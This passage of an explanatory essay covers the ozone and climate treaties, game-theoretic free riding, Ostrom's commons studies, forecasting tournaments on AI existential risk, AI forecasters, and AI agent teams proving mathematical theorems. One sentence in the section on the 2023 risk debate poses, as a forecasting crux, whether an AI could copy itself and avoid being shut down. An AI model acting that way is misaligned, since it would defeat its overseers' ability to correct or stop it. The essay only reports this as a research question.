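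The solution created another problem, because manufacturers eventually replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, governments agreed to reduce HFCs too. The 2022 assessment estimated that this would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, as the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), and almost all the countries involved have met their first targets.

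The record is weaker on unsolved problems. The treaty exempts feedstocks, chemicals that factories turn into other products, because it assumes that little escapes. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that rising feedstock emissions, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. Governments postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025, according to IISD, a research institute that follows the negotiations.

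Scientists also measure more HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas, in the atmosphere than countries' reported emissions can explain. The Ozone Secretariat reports that governments asked for more analysis at their November 2026 meeting but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. The existing network is shrinking, and the WMO has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing (Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026)). With fewer stations, unreported emissions like those of CFC-11 could go unnoticed for longer.

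### Climate: early warnings and rising emissions

Scientists warned about the climate almost as early. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney told the US government that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. In 1990 the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected that, without action, the world would warm about another 1°C by 2025, which was only slightly more than it did.

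In 1992 governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, without saying what level was dangerous. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 legally required industrial countries to cut their emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012, but set no targets for China or India. The United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified it. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus a 30 per cent penalty, in the next period, but it could avoid this by not taking part in that period. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, withdrew.

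The Paris Agreement of 2015 required less of each country and included nearly all of them. Governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C, but each country sets its own emissions target and is not compelled to meet it. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares these pledges with the goal every year. Its October 2026 report, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts emissions in 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 50 per cent more than in 1990. Current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100. It is too late to avoid passing 1.5°C, but deep cuts could still limit the peak to 1.7 or 1.8°C and bring temperatures back down by the end of the century. That would require emissions to fall by 45 per cent between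 2025 and 2035, to about 32 billion tonnes. If every country kept its latest pledge, emissions would fall by only 11 to 15 per cent, to 50 or 52 billion tonnes.

There has been some progress. A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) had lowered its projection of warming under current policies from 3.1°C to 2.8°C. A third of that drop came from a change in method, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, and UNEP expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C. More encouragingly, solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts of ten years ago.

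| Part of long-horizon agency | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a goal | Good: binding cuts 13 years after the first warning | Fair: a temperature limit only in 2015, with voluntary national targets |
| Keeping to it | Good: every country joined and CFC production nearly ended | Poor: major emitters have left, and emissions have risen |
| Noticing failure | Good so far, but monitoring is getting worse | Good: UNEP measures the shortfall every year |
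| Correcting course | Good: several rounds of tighter limits, though feedstocks remain exempt | Poor: pledges offer at most a third of the cuts needed by 2035 |

The ozone and climate plans differ least in how well governments notice failure. Governments know how far they are from their climate goal, so something else must explain their poor results.

### Why each country waits for the others

Suppose ten countries can each pay 1 to reduce pollution, and each payment gives every country a benefit of 0.3. Each payment then produces a total benefit of 3, three times its cost. But the country that pays gets back only 0.3, so it loses 0.7.

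| Other countries that pay | Result for a country that pays | Result for a country that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Each country is better off by 0.7 if it does not pay, whatever the others do. If all ten reason this way, they all get nothing, although each could have had 2.

The economist Scott Barrett, whose 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft* compares the two treaties, showed that an ordinary treaty improves on this only a little. Suppose a treaty's members pay only as long as paying leaves them better off than having no treaty. With four members, each gets 0.2. If one leaves, the other three would lose 0.1 each by continuing, so they stop and the one that left gets nothing. All four therefore have a reason to stay. With five members, each gets 0.5, but a member that leaves gets 1.2, because the other four still gain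 by continuing. The treaty therefore settles at four members, with a total gain of 8 out of a possible 20.

A larger treaty fails here because its members cannot credibly threaten to stop. They would be hurting themselves to punish one country.

### How the Montreal Protocol changed the sums

The Montreal Protocol added a more credible threat by restricting its members' trade with non-members in CFCs and in products containing them, such as refrigerators. In the ten-country example, suppose members and non-members stop trading certain goods with each other, and each lost trading partner costs a country 0.2. If the other nine are members, staying out saves the tenth country 0.7 but costs it 1.8 in lost trade, so it will join.

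This works only once enough countries have joined. With seven members, an eighth gets 1.0 by joining and 0.7 by staying out, but with six, a seventh gets 0.5 by joining and 0.6 by staying out. The treaty has to reach seven members some other way, and after that, countries gain by joining. The Montreal Protocol suited this problem because it took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country risked being the only one to pay.

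Trade restrictions would have been a harsh way to recruit poor countries, which had done little to cause the damage and wanted cheap refrigerators. So in 1990 richer countries created a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs. This can make sense even for a selfish donor. If nine countries split the tenth country's cost of 1, each pays about 0.11 and gets a benefit of 0.3. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. For 2027 to 2029 governments have agreed on $695 million for the fund, nearly half of it left over from earlier years. This is about $230 million a year, far less than the $15 billion a year that the G20's panel wants for shared defences against pandemics.

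Substitutes changed the calculation more directly. If a cheaper technology cuts a country's cost from 1 to 0.2, the country gains 0.1 by paying even if nobody else does, so the dilemma disappears. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. It also stood to profit from selling them.

The United States may have faced little dilemma. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The estimated benefit was about $1.4 trillion even if the United States cut CFCs alone. These estimates depend heavily on the value placed on lives far in the future, but the country would still have gained by acting alone even if the benefits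 were overstated by a factor of 50. The treaty is therefore weaker evidence of humanity's ability to cooperate than its success suggests, because its most powerful member needed little persuading.

The Kyoto Protocol looked much less attractive to the United States. In 2000 the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that it would cost the country $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. Many economists now expect much more damage from warming than they did then, and the estimate covered only a small first step. But an American president who compared the figures for the two treaties had a good national reason to support the Montreal Protocol and not Kyoto.

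The Montreal Protocol's trade measures would also be hard to copy. CFCs were used in a short list of products, but fossil fuels help to make nearly everything. Banning trade with countries outside a climate treaty would badly hurt the treaty's members, so those countries might not believe the threat. The European Union's milder measure, a charge on the carbon emitted in making certain imports, took effect in 2026. Cheap solar and wind power may help more because, like the CFC substitutes, they lower the cost of acting alone.

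### Ostrom's villages

People sometimes cooperate without a government to enforce it, even though the ten-country calculation can make this look almost impossible. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades collecting such cases. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they can feed over the winter. Villagers were still applying it in the twentieth century, many generations after the people who agreed to it had died.

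The successful communities Ostrom studied tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, users who helped to write the rules and watched one another, and penalties that began small and rose for repeat offenders. She also described communities where these conditions were missing and cooperation broke down.

Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested some of this in the laboratory in 1992. Groups of eight students shared a resource that paid everyone less if the group overused it. Groups that could not talk earned about a fifth of the possible gain, while those that could talk repeatedly earned nearly three-quarters, although nothing bound them to keep their promises. Groups that also chose their own system of fines did best, at around 90 per cent. In the ten-country calculation, talk should make no difference, because each country does better by breaking its word. People evidently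 also care about things that calculation leaves out, such as their reputation and whether others are being fair.

Ostrom's largest communities had about 15,000 members, who shared one place and often expected their children to live there. Governments know one another less well, change every few years and cannot fine a large country that breaks its word. But there are fewer than 200 of them, and about 20 produce most of the world's emissions, so the number of parties alone is not the obstacle. Ostrom argued late in her life that cities, regions and companies should cut emissions without waiting for a global treaty, partly because many of the measures also bring local benefits such as cleaner air. Her cases make this seem reasonable, but they do not show that local action would reduce emissions enough.

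### What one person could do

Rowland died in 2012 and Molina in 2020. If the Antarctic hole closes in 2066, that will be 92 years after their warning. No individual can pursue a goal for that long, but successive staff can under a treaty with a secretariat, a budget and annual meetings, even if none of them stays for more than a few decades.

Within a lifetime, though, one person can be very persistent. The American chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa in 1958 and kept the programme going until he died in 2005. He often had to resist officials who wanted to stop paying for it, and governments and institutions with far more money repeatedly came close to ending it. His record became some of the best evidence that carbon dioxide was building up in the atmosphere. Colleagues led by his son Ralph have continued the measurements since.

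Keeling could also change his plans without asking a rival's permission. If one person owned all ten countries in the earlier example, that person would pay 10, collect 30 and have no reason to hesitate. Governments have to bargain over each step, and any of them can hold out for better terms. A single person does not face this obstacle, but may still fail to persist, as the employees who never got round to saving for retirement did.

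### A failure of agency or a conflict of interest?

A country that depends on oil exports may lose from a rapid end to fossil fuels, even if the world as a whole gains. Its government can understand the science fully, pursue its own goal for decades and still help to block an agreement. Calling this bad planning by humanity assumes that humanity has a single goal, which the voting problems in pandemic policy already made doubtful.

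But countries with conflicting interests can still make a deal. If the gains from cutting emissions are larger than the losses, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, as the ozone fund's donors were. A group that misses such a gain has failed collectively, even if each member acted sensibly on its own. The sums would be far larger than for CFCs, and voters in rich countries may refuse to pay an oil exporter to stop selling oil. But these are problems of bargaining and trust, which better institutions might reduce.

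The conflict between generations is harder to settle, because many of the people who would gain most are not yet born and cannot pay anyone today. The philosopher John Broome and the economist Duncan Foley have proposed that governments borrow to pay for the cuts and leave the debt to later generations, who would also inherit a better climate and could still be better off overall. This might work, but it relies on future taxpayers repaying a debt they did not agree to.

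Governments' plans would lead to 2.6°C of warming, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*, compared with 2.8°C under their current policies. That 0.2°C difference is the part of the shortfall that is a failure of agency, because governments have not yet arranged to deliver what they promised. The gap between 2.6°C and the "well below 2°C" they agreed to in Paris is at least three times as large, and it consists of cuts that no government has offered to make. Better follow-through would close the smaller gap. Closing the larger one would take either a new agreement or technology cheap enough to make an agreement unnecessary. Every five years of waiting for either, with emissions at the current rate, adds about 0.1°C to peak warming.

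## Forecasting tournaments and disputes that do not close

Plans for pandemics and the climate rest on forecasts, and well-qualified people often disagree about what will happen. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts held fundamentally different views of how the Cold War was going, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock then collected predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics and checked them against events. On average, the experts did only slightly better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming recent trends would continue.

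Researchers have since found that combining forecasts makes them considerably more accurate on questions that are resolved within a year or so, but it has done much less to reduce disagreement about questions whose answers are decades away.

### Why averages do well

Suppose three people guess how many sweets are in a jar that holds 100. They guess 80, 98 and 140, so their average is 106.

| Guess | Squared distance from the true value (100) | Squared distance from the average guess (106) |
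|---|---|---|
| 80 | 400 | 676 |
| 98 | 4 | 64 |
| 140 | 1,600 | 1,156 |
| Average | 668 | 632 |

The average guess is wrong by 6, so its squared error is 36, which is exactly 668 − 632. This always works. If t is the true value, x is each person's guess and c is the average guess, then:

(c − t)² = average of (x − t)² − average of (x − c)²

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the guesses. If x is one person's guess, c is the crowd's average guess and t is the true value, then x − t equals (x − c) + (c − t). When we square this and average over everyone, the cross term, 2(x − c)(c − t), becomes zero because the deviations above and below c cancel out.

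The spread can't be negative, so by this measure the crowd is never worse than its average member. Unlike Condorcet's jury theorem, the identity holds even if people copy one another, but copying removes most of the benefit of averaging. If the guesses were 130, 140 and 150, the crowd's squared error would be 1,600, only slightly less than the individual average of 1,667.

The identity doesn't say that the crowd beats its best member. Here the best guess was 98, with a squared error of only 4.

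### Choosing the best person afterwards

Nobody knew that 98 was the best guess until someone counted the sweets. If we pick the winner after the count, we select for luck as well as skill, and the effect can be large.

If three equally good guessers make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 20, each has an average squared error of 400 over many jars, and the average of their three guesses has one of about 133. If a researcher picks the closest guess for each jar, those guesses have an average squared error of about 77. No single guesser achieved 77, because the winner changes from jar to jar, so the lower figure doesn't show that an individual beat the crowd. Anyone who had to choose one guesser in advance would have had an average squared error of 400.

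Few large studies have picked out their best individuals in advance and then scored them on new questions. The Good Judgment Project did.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which teams of researchers competed to forecast world events, such as whether a country would leave the eurozone. Most of the nearly 500 questions had answers within a year. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and did so well that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years.

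The project randomly assigned volunteers to forecast alone, discuss questions in teams, or trade in prediction markets. Some also received about an hour of training in probability. The organisers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Because the Brier score is a squared error, the averaging identity applies to it too.

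After the first year, the organisers named the top 2 per cent of forecasters superforecasters and put them in teams of about a dozen. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report in their 2015 book *Superforecasting* that about 70 per cent of superforecasters stayed in the top 2 per cent from one year to the next. If the rankings had been pure luck, only about 2 per cent would have stayed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) takes the tournament as proof that scoring forecasts can identify people and methods that do much better than the baseline.

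So the delegation argument holds for forecasting tournaments, since a group can find its best forecasters in advance. But those forecasters also did better together. Tetlock and Gardner report that people who joined a team of superforecasters became about 50 per cent more accurate than the year before, though some of that gain may have come from practice.

### Teams, markets and weighted averages

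A prediction market turns a forecast into a price. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If the contract costs 70 cents, a trader who thinks the event is 80 per cent likely expects to make 10 cents by buying it, and buying pushes the price up. People with better information have a reason to trade more, so their views can count for more in the price without anybody having to identify them.

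In the Good Judgment Project, ordinary teams beat the plain average of the crowd by about 10 per cent. Prediction markets beat those teams by about 20 per cent, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15 to 30 per cent. The markets used play money, and Tetlock and Gardner acknowledge that larger markets with real money might do better.

In 2017, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues used data from the same project to compare prediction markets with averaged forecasts. The markets beat a plain average of people's forecasts. But they did worse than an average of the teams' forecasts when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the result further from 50 per cent.

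That last step is useful because an average can understate what the group's combined evidence supports. Suppose four people start at 50 per cent, and each finds a different piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70 per cent. Their average is 70 per cent, but someone who had all four pieces should be about 97 per cent sure, because the odds multiply to (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. If all four had read the same newspaper article, 70 per cent would be right. The best adjustment therefore depends on how much information the forecasters share, which the project estimated from past questions.

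A good market price is very hard to beat. ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with people, takes some of its questions from prediction markets and similar websites, and gives entrants the current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 entrants had scored worse than the price they were given. The benchmark had tested 527 by August, and none had convincingly beaten the price. If all 527 had been only as good as the price, about 26 would still have seemed to beat it by luck in an ordinary 5 per cent significance test, so one impressive record among so many entrants is weak evidence of skill.

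### Four months of paid argument

Tetlock and others then tried the same approach on human extinction, although Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change or biological threats.

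Participants first forecast alone, then worked in online groups with people of their own type, and later with the other side. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they debated 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

The organisers could not reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so they paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. The table gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts, from an account by the institute and Rose Hadshar. Catastrophe means that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

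| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 about eight times as high as the other side did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's estimate in four months.

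Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower risk estimates. This may not favour the superforecasters. Hadshar notes that their advantage came entirely from predicting one another. They are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together, so they may have known what their friends thought.

The sample of experts was also skewed. Readers discussing the full report in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* point out that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and AI risk is a major concern in that movement.

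Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, said the persuasion was spread too thinly over the 59 questions, and that he hadn't noticed any experts with a strong background in machine learning. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, which quotes him at length, adds that both groups gave sensible, similar answers to questions with clear historical data but disagreed about things that had never happened before.

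### Why the two sides disagree

If the format was to blame, a smaller and more intensive debate should have worked better. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the institute ran in April and May 2023. Eleven people concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, debated a single question for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

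At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which civilisation does not recover) by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10 per cent. By the end, the figures were 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent. The debate did not cause all of this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

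The sides did understand each other. Each could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation.

They also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The two sides were mostly waiting for different evidence. The concerned group wanted to know how research on controlling AI would go, while the sceptics wanted to see whether AI would behave harmfully in practice.

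Over a longer period they were much closer. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause some very bad outcome within a thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. That question included outcomes well short of extinction, such as a large fall in well-being, which made agreement easier. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

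Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to basic assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and no fact about AI can refute either starting point.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. If two ideal reasoners begin with the same assumptions, and their current probabilities are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be the same. The groups in the experiment knew each other's probabilities but began with different assumptions, so even ideal reasoners in their place could have kept disagreeing.

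The participants probably weren't ideal reasoners. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result that could embarrass them is due in their lifetime. In the 2022 tournament, strong believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, as this explanation predicts. In 2023, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds.

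Even waiting until 2100 may not settle the dispute. The superforecasters put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity by then at 0.38 per cent, and the experts put it at 3 per cent. If it doesn't happen, someone who began undecided between the two estimates should raise their confidence in the superforecasters only from 50 to 50.7 per cent, because both groups considered survival very likely.

### Checking the short-term forecasts

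The 2022 tournament also included questions that would resolve sooner, partly to find out which side was the better guide. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* when 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across four AI benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7 per cent. These four results are not independent tests, because anyone who expected slow progress in general would have got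 all of them wrong.

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters about the price of green hydrogen, which was $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. The crowd therefore forecast better than most of its members, even though they never came to agree, but it did not beat a simple rule that extended existing trends.

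The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. It found no significant link between how well people did on the 38 short-term questions and how worried they were about extinction.

### The discursive dilemma

Averaging gives a group a single number, but when the group has to agree on reasons as well as a conclusion, combining its members' views can produce judgments that contradict each other. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit called a general version of this problem the discursive dilemma.

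Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes a customer money. By law, the builder must pay if there was a valid contract and the builder broke it.

| Judge | Was the contract valid? | Did the builder break it? | Must the builder pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the court's majority votes lead it to the inconsistent conclusion that the contract was valid, that the builder broke it and that the builder owes nothing.

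Condorcet's cycles came from combining preferences, whereas here the judges disagree about facts and law. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers to connected questions like these if it accepts every consistent set of views, counts all members equally and treats every question in the same way.

The court can avoid the dilemma by giving up one of those conditions. If it votes only on the two reasons and derives the verdict from them, the builder pays even though two of the three judges think he shouldn't. If it votes only on the verdict, it has no reason for that verdict that a majority accepts. If each judge answered the two factual questions by tossing a coin, the dilemma would arise about 9 per cent of the time, so most courts would rarely face it.

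A crowd's probability forecast can similarly depend on whether the organiser averages people's answers at each step or their final estimates. Suppose one forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a powerful AI will exist by some date, and a 10 per cent chance that it causes a disaster if it does. Another gives 20 per cent and 50 per cent. Multiplying each forecaster's answers puts the risk of disaster at 8 and 10 per cent, which averages 9. But if the organiser averages the answers at each step first, the result is 50 per cent times 30 per cent, or 15 per cent, which is higher than either forecaster's estimate.

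### Defect or safeguard?

An individual can avoid an unending dispute by making up their mind. After reading the results of the 2022 tournament, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction from 33 per cent to 20 or 25 per cent, which settled the question for him. But a person who decides alone can be badly wrong and have nobody to object.

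The averaging identity shows what a group gains and loses by agreeing. If the three people guessing sweets all move to 106 without learning anything new, their individual errors fall, but the crowd's squared error stays at 36. If they all defer to the person who guessed 140, the crowd's squared error rises to 1,600. Discussion helps when it brings out facts or exposes mistakes, but it does harm when people just follow the most confident speaker.

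In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had the better-documented record, so by the delegation argument the AI experts should have deferred to them. The tournament would then have lost its better forecasts of AI progress. It would have lost its better forecast of hydrogen prices if the superforecasters had instead deferred to the climate experts. Keeping both views was useful because nobody knew in 2022 which would turn out better on which question.

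But disagreement is not always a sign of healthy caution. In the 2023 debate, the two sides' typical estimates differed by a factor of 250 at the start and about 170 at the end. The lack of decisive evidence can explain why the two sides did not meet, but it is a weaker excuse for moving so little after weeks of argument with able people who disagreed. Scientists who run joint experiments with their rivals can check the results, which nobody can yet do for the year 2100, and they seem to do somewhat better. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34 per cent of surveyed participants reported a change of belief, 24 per cent reported none and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

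Demonstrability explains much of this difference, just as it decided whether small groups adopted a correct answer. A dispute can stay open because people are stubborn, or because nobody can show conclusively who is right.

A group can act on a threat without settling a dispute about the odds, so a government may not need to wait for the two sides to agree on a probability. Hadshar reports that the institute also asked the 2022 participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among different threats. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. Several sceptics in the 2023 study said that even a 1 per cent risk was far too high.

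### AI systems against the best human forecasters

By July 2026, AI systems had likely matched top human forecasters on the kind of short-term questions that made superforecasters famous. In an earlier round of ForecastBench, the best model trailed the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 to their 0.081 (lower is better), and the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

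Cassi's system also ranked above superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites, which often call for judgement about one-off events. That spring, superforecasters had still led on those questions, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. It was published by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome. The comparison also relies on human predictions from 2024, when superforecasters last took part in the benchmark, so the institute has to adjust for the different questions used since then.

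The forecasting website Metaculus compares people and AI systems more directly by giving them the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals finished above every AI system. Choosing good members for a team mattered more than adding members, since all 274 AI systems combined did much worse than the best ten combined and trailed the professionals by 12 points.

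On ForecastBench, the superforecasters' score comes from the median of a group. That median is usually more accurate than any particular member, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier update objected. An AI system that equals it has therefore probably overtaken most individual superforecasters. Cassi's system also combines several models, and has another model review their reasoning before it produces a probability.

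Speed and cost may matter as much as accuracy. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. He adds that researchers still need to find out how well AI handles other kinds of question, including how one event would change the chance of another, such as how an election result would affect the risk of a stock market crash. Governments need answers like these to choose between policies, but the answers are hard to score because only one of the possible results happens.

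An AI that outperformed every human on short-term forecasting questions would still not settle the argument about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy over two or three years did not predict their views about 2100, and there is no obvious reason to expect a machine's accuracy to be more informative. The institute will be able to test a longer period in 2030, when its next large set of questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that there is AGI, an AI system roughly as capable as a human at most cognitive tasks. The superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.

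## Teams of AI agents as a new kind of collective

In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 AI agents solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics in 88 hours. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. These agents were copies of one model, so they had no star player to defer to, unlike the World team in its game against Kasparov.

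The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, it had been open for about 90 years and was one of seven problems that carried a $1 million prize. Mathematicians wanted to know whether speeds in a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

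OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff asked some groups of agents to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Agents could send messages only within their own group. Other groups worked on other prize problems and on a few easier questions. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle one of these easier questions, which concerned a fluid without viscosity (internal friction).

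The staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the solution to the easier question. They encouraged groups to try different approaches, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to summarize the best ideas from each, and passed these summaries on. The winning group had received one. Another model spent 17 more hours writing a version of the proof that a computer could check.

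People therefore still chose which problem to back and decided when groups should share ideas, which was some of what Daniel Gorenstein had done for the classification of finite simple groups. OpenAI's announcement does not explain how the 10,000 agents divided the work. These agents and the other groups on the problem sent 2.7 million messages in total. Since 10,000 agents form about 50 million pairs, most pairs cannot have exchanged even one private message.

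Credit for the result is disputed. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of adopting a method that he and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge were using. OpenAI denies the accusation.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

A month earlier, dozens of agents running on Anthropic's model Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The agents translated a simplified version of his proof into Lean, the language that Axiom's agents later used for the classification. They took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems.

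Anthropic reports that in the first attempts, the agents had some early success but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The researcher in charge, Tianyi Peng, then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from his group at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab involved, describes the platform's main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could find an unproved statement in the tree and start work on it. Irina Krush's analysis tree had helped the World team against Kasparov in much the same way.

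Lean checked every finished proof, so no agent had to trust another's reasoning. But Lean can't detect that an unproved statement is false, and an agent could waste days trying to prove one. Other agents therefore usually checked each statement first and caught several false ones, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. The agents also corrected one another's plans. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's method, and the second agent checked the point and dropped its plan.

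People wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal, though Peng sometimes suggested what to do next.

Both projects suited a collective unusually well because a long proof splits into smaller results, and Lean can immediately check whether each one is correct. Most work has no such checker. Lean lets agents recognise and share each correct step, and in Lorge and Solomon's formula, groups gain most when their members can do this.

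### One agent against a small team

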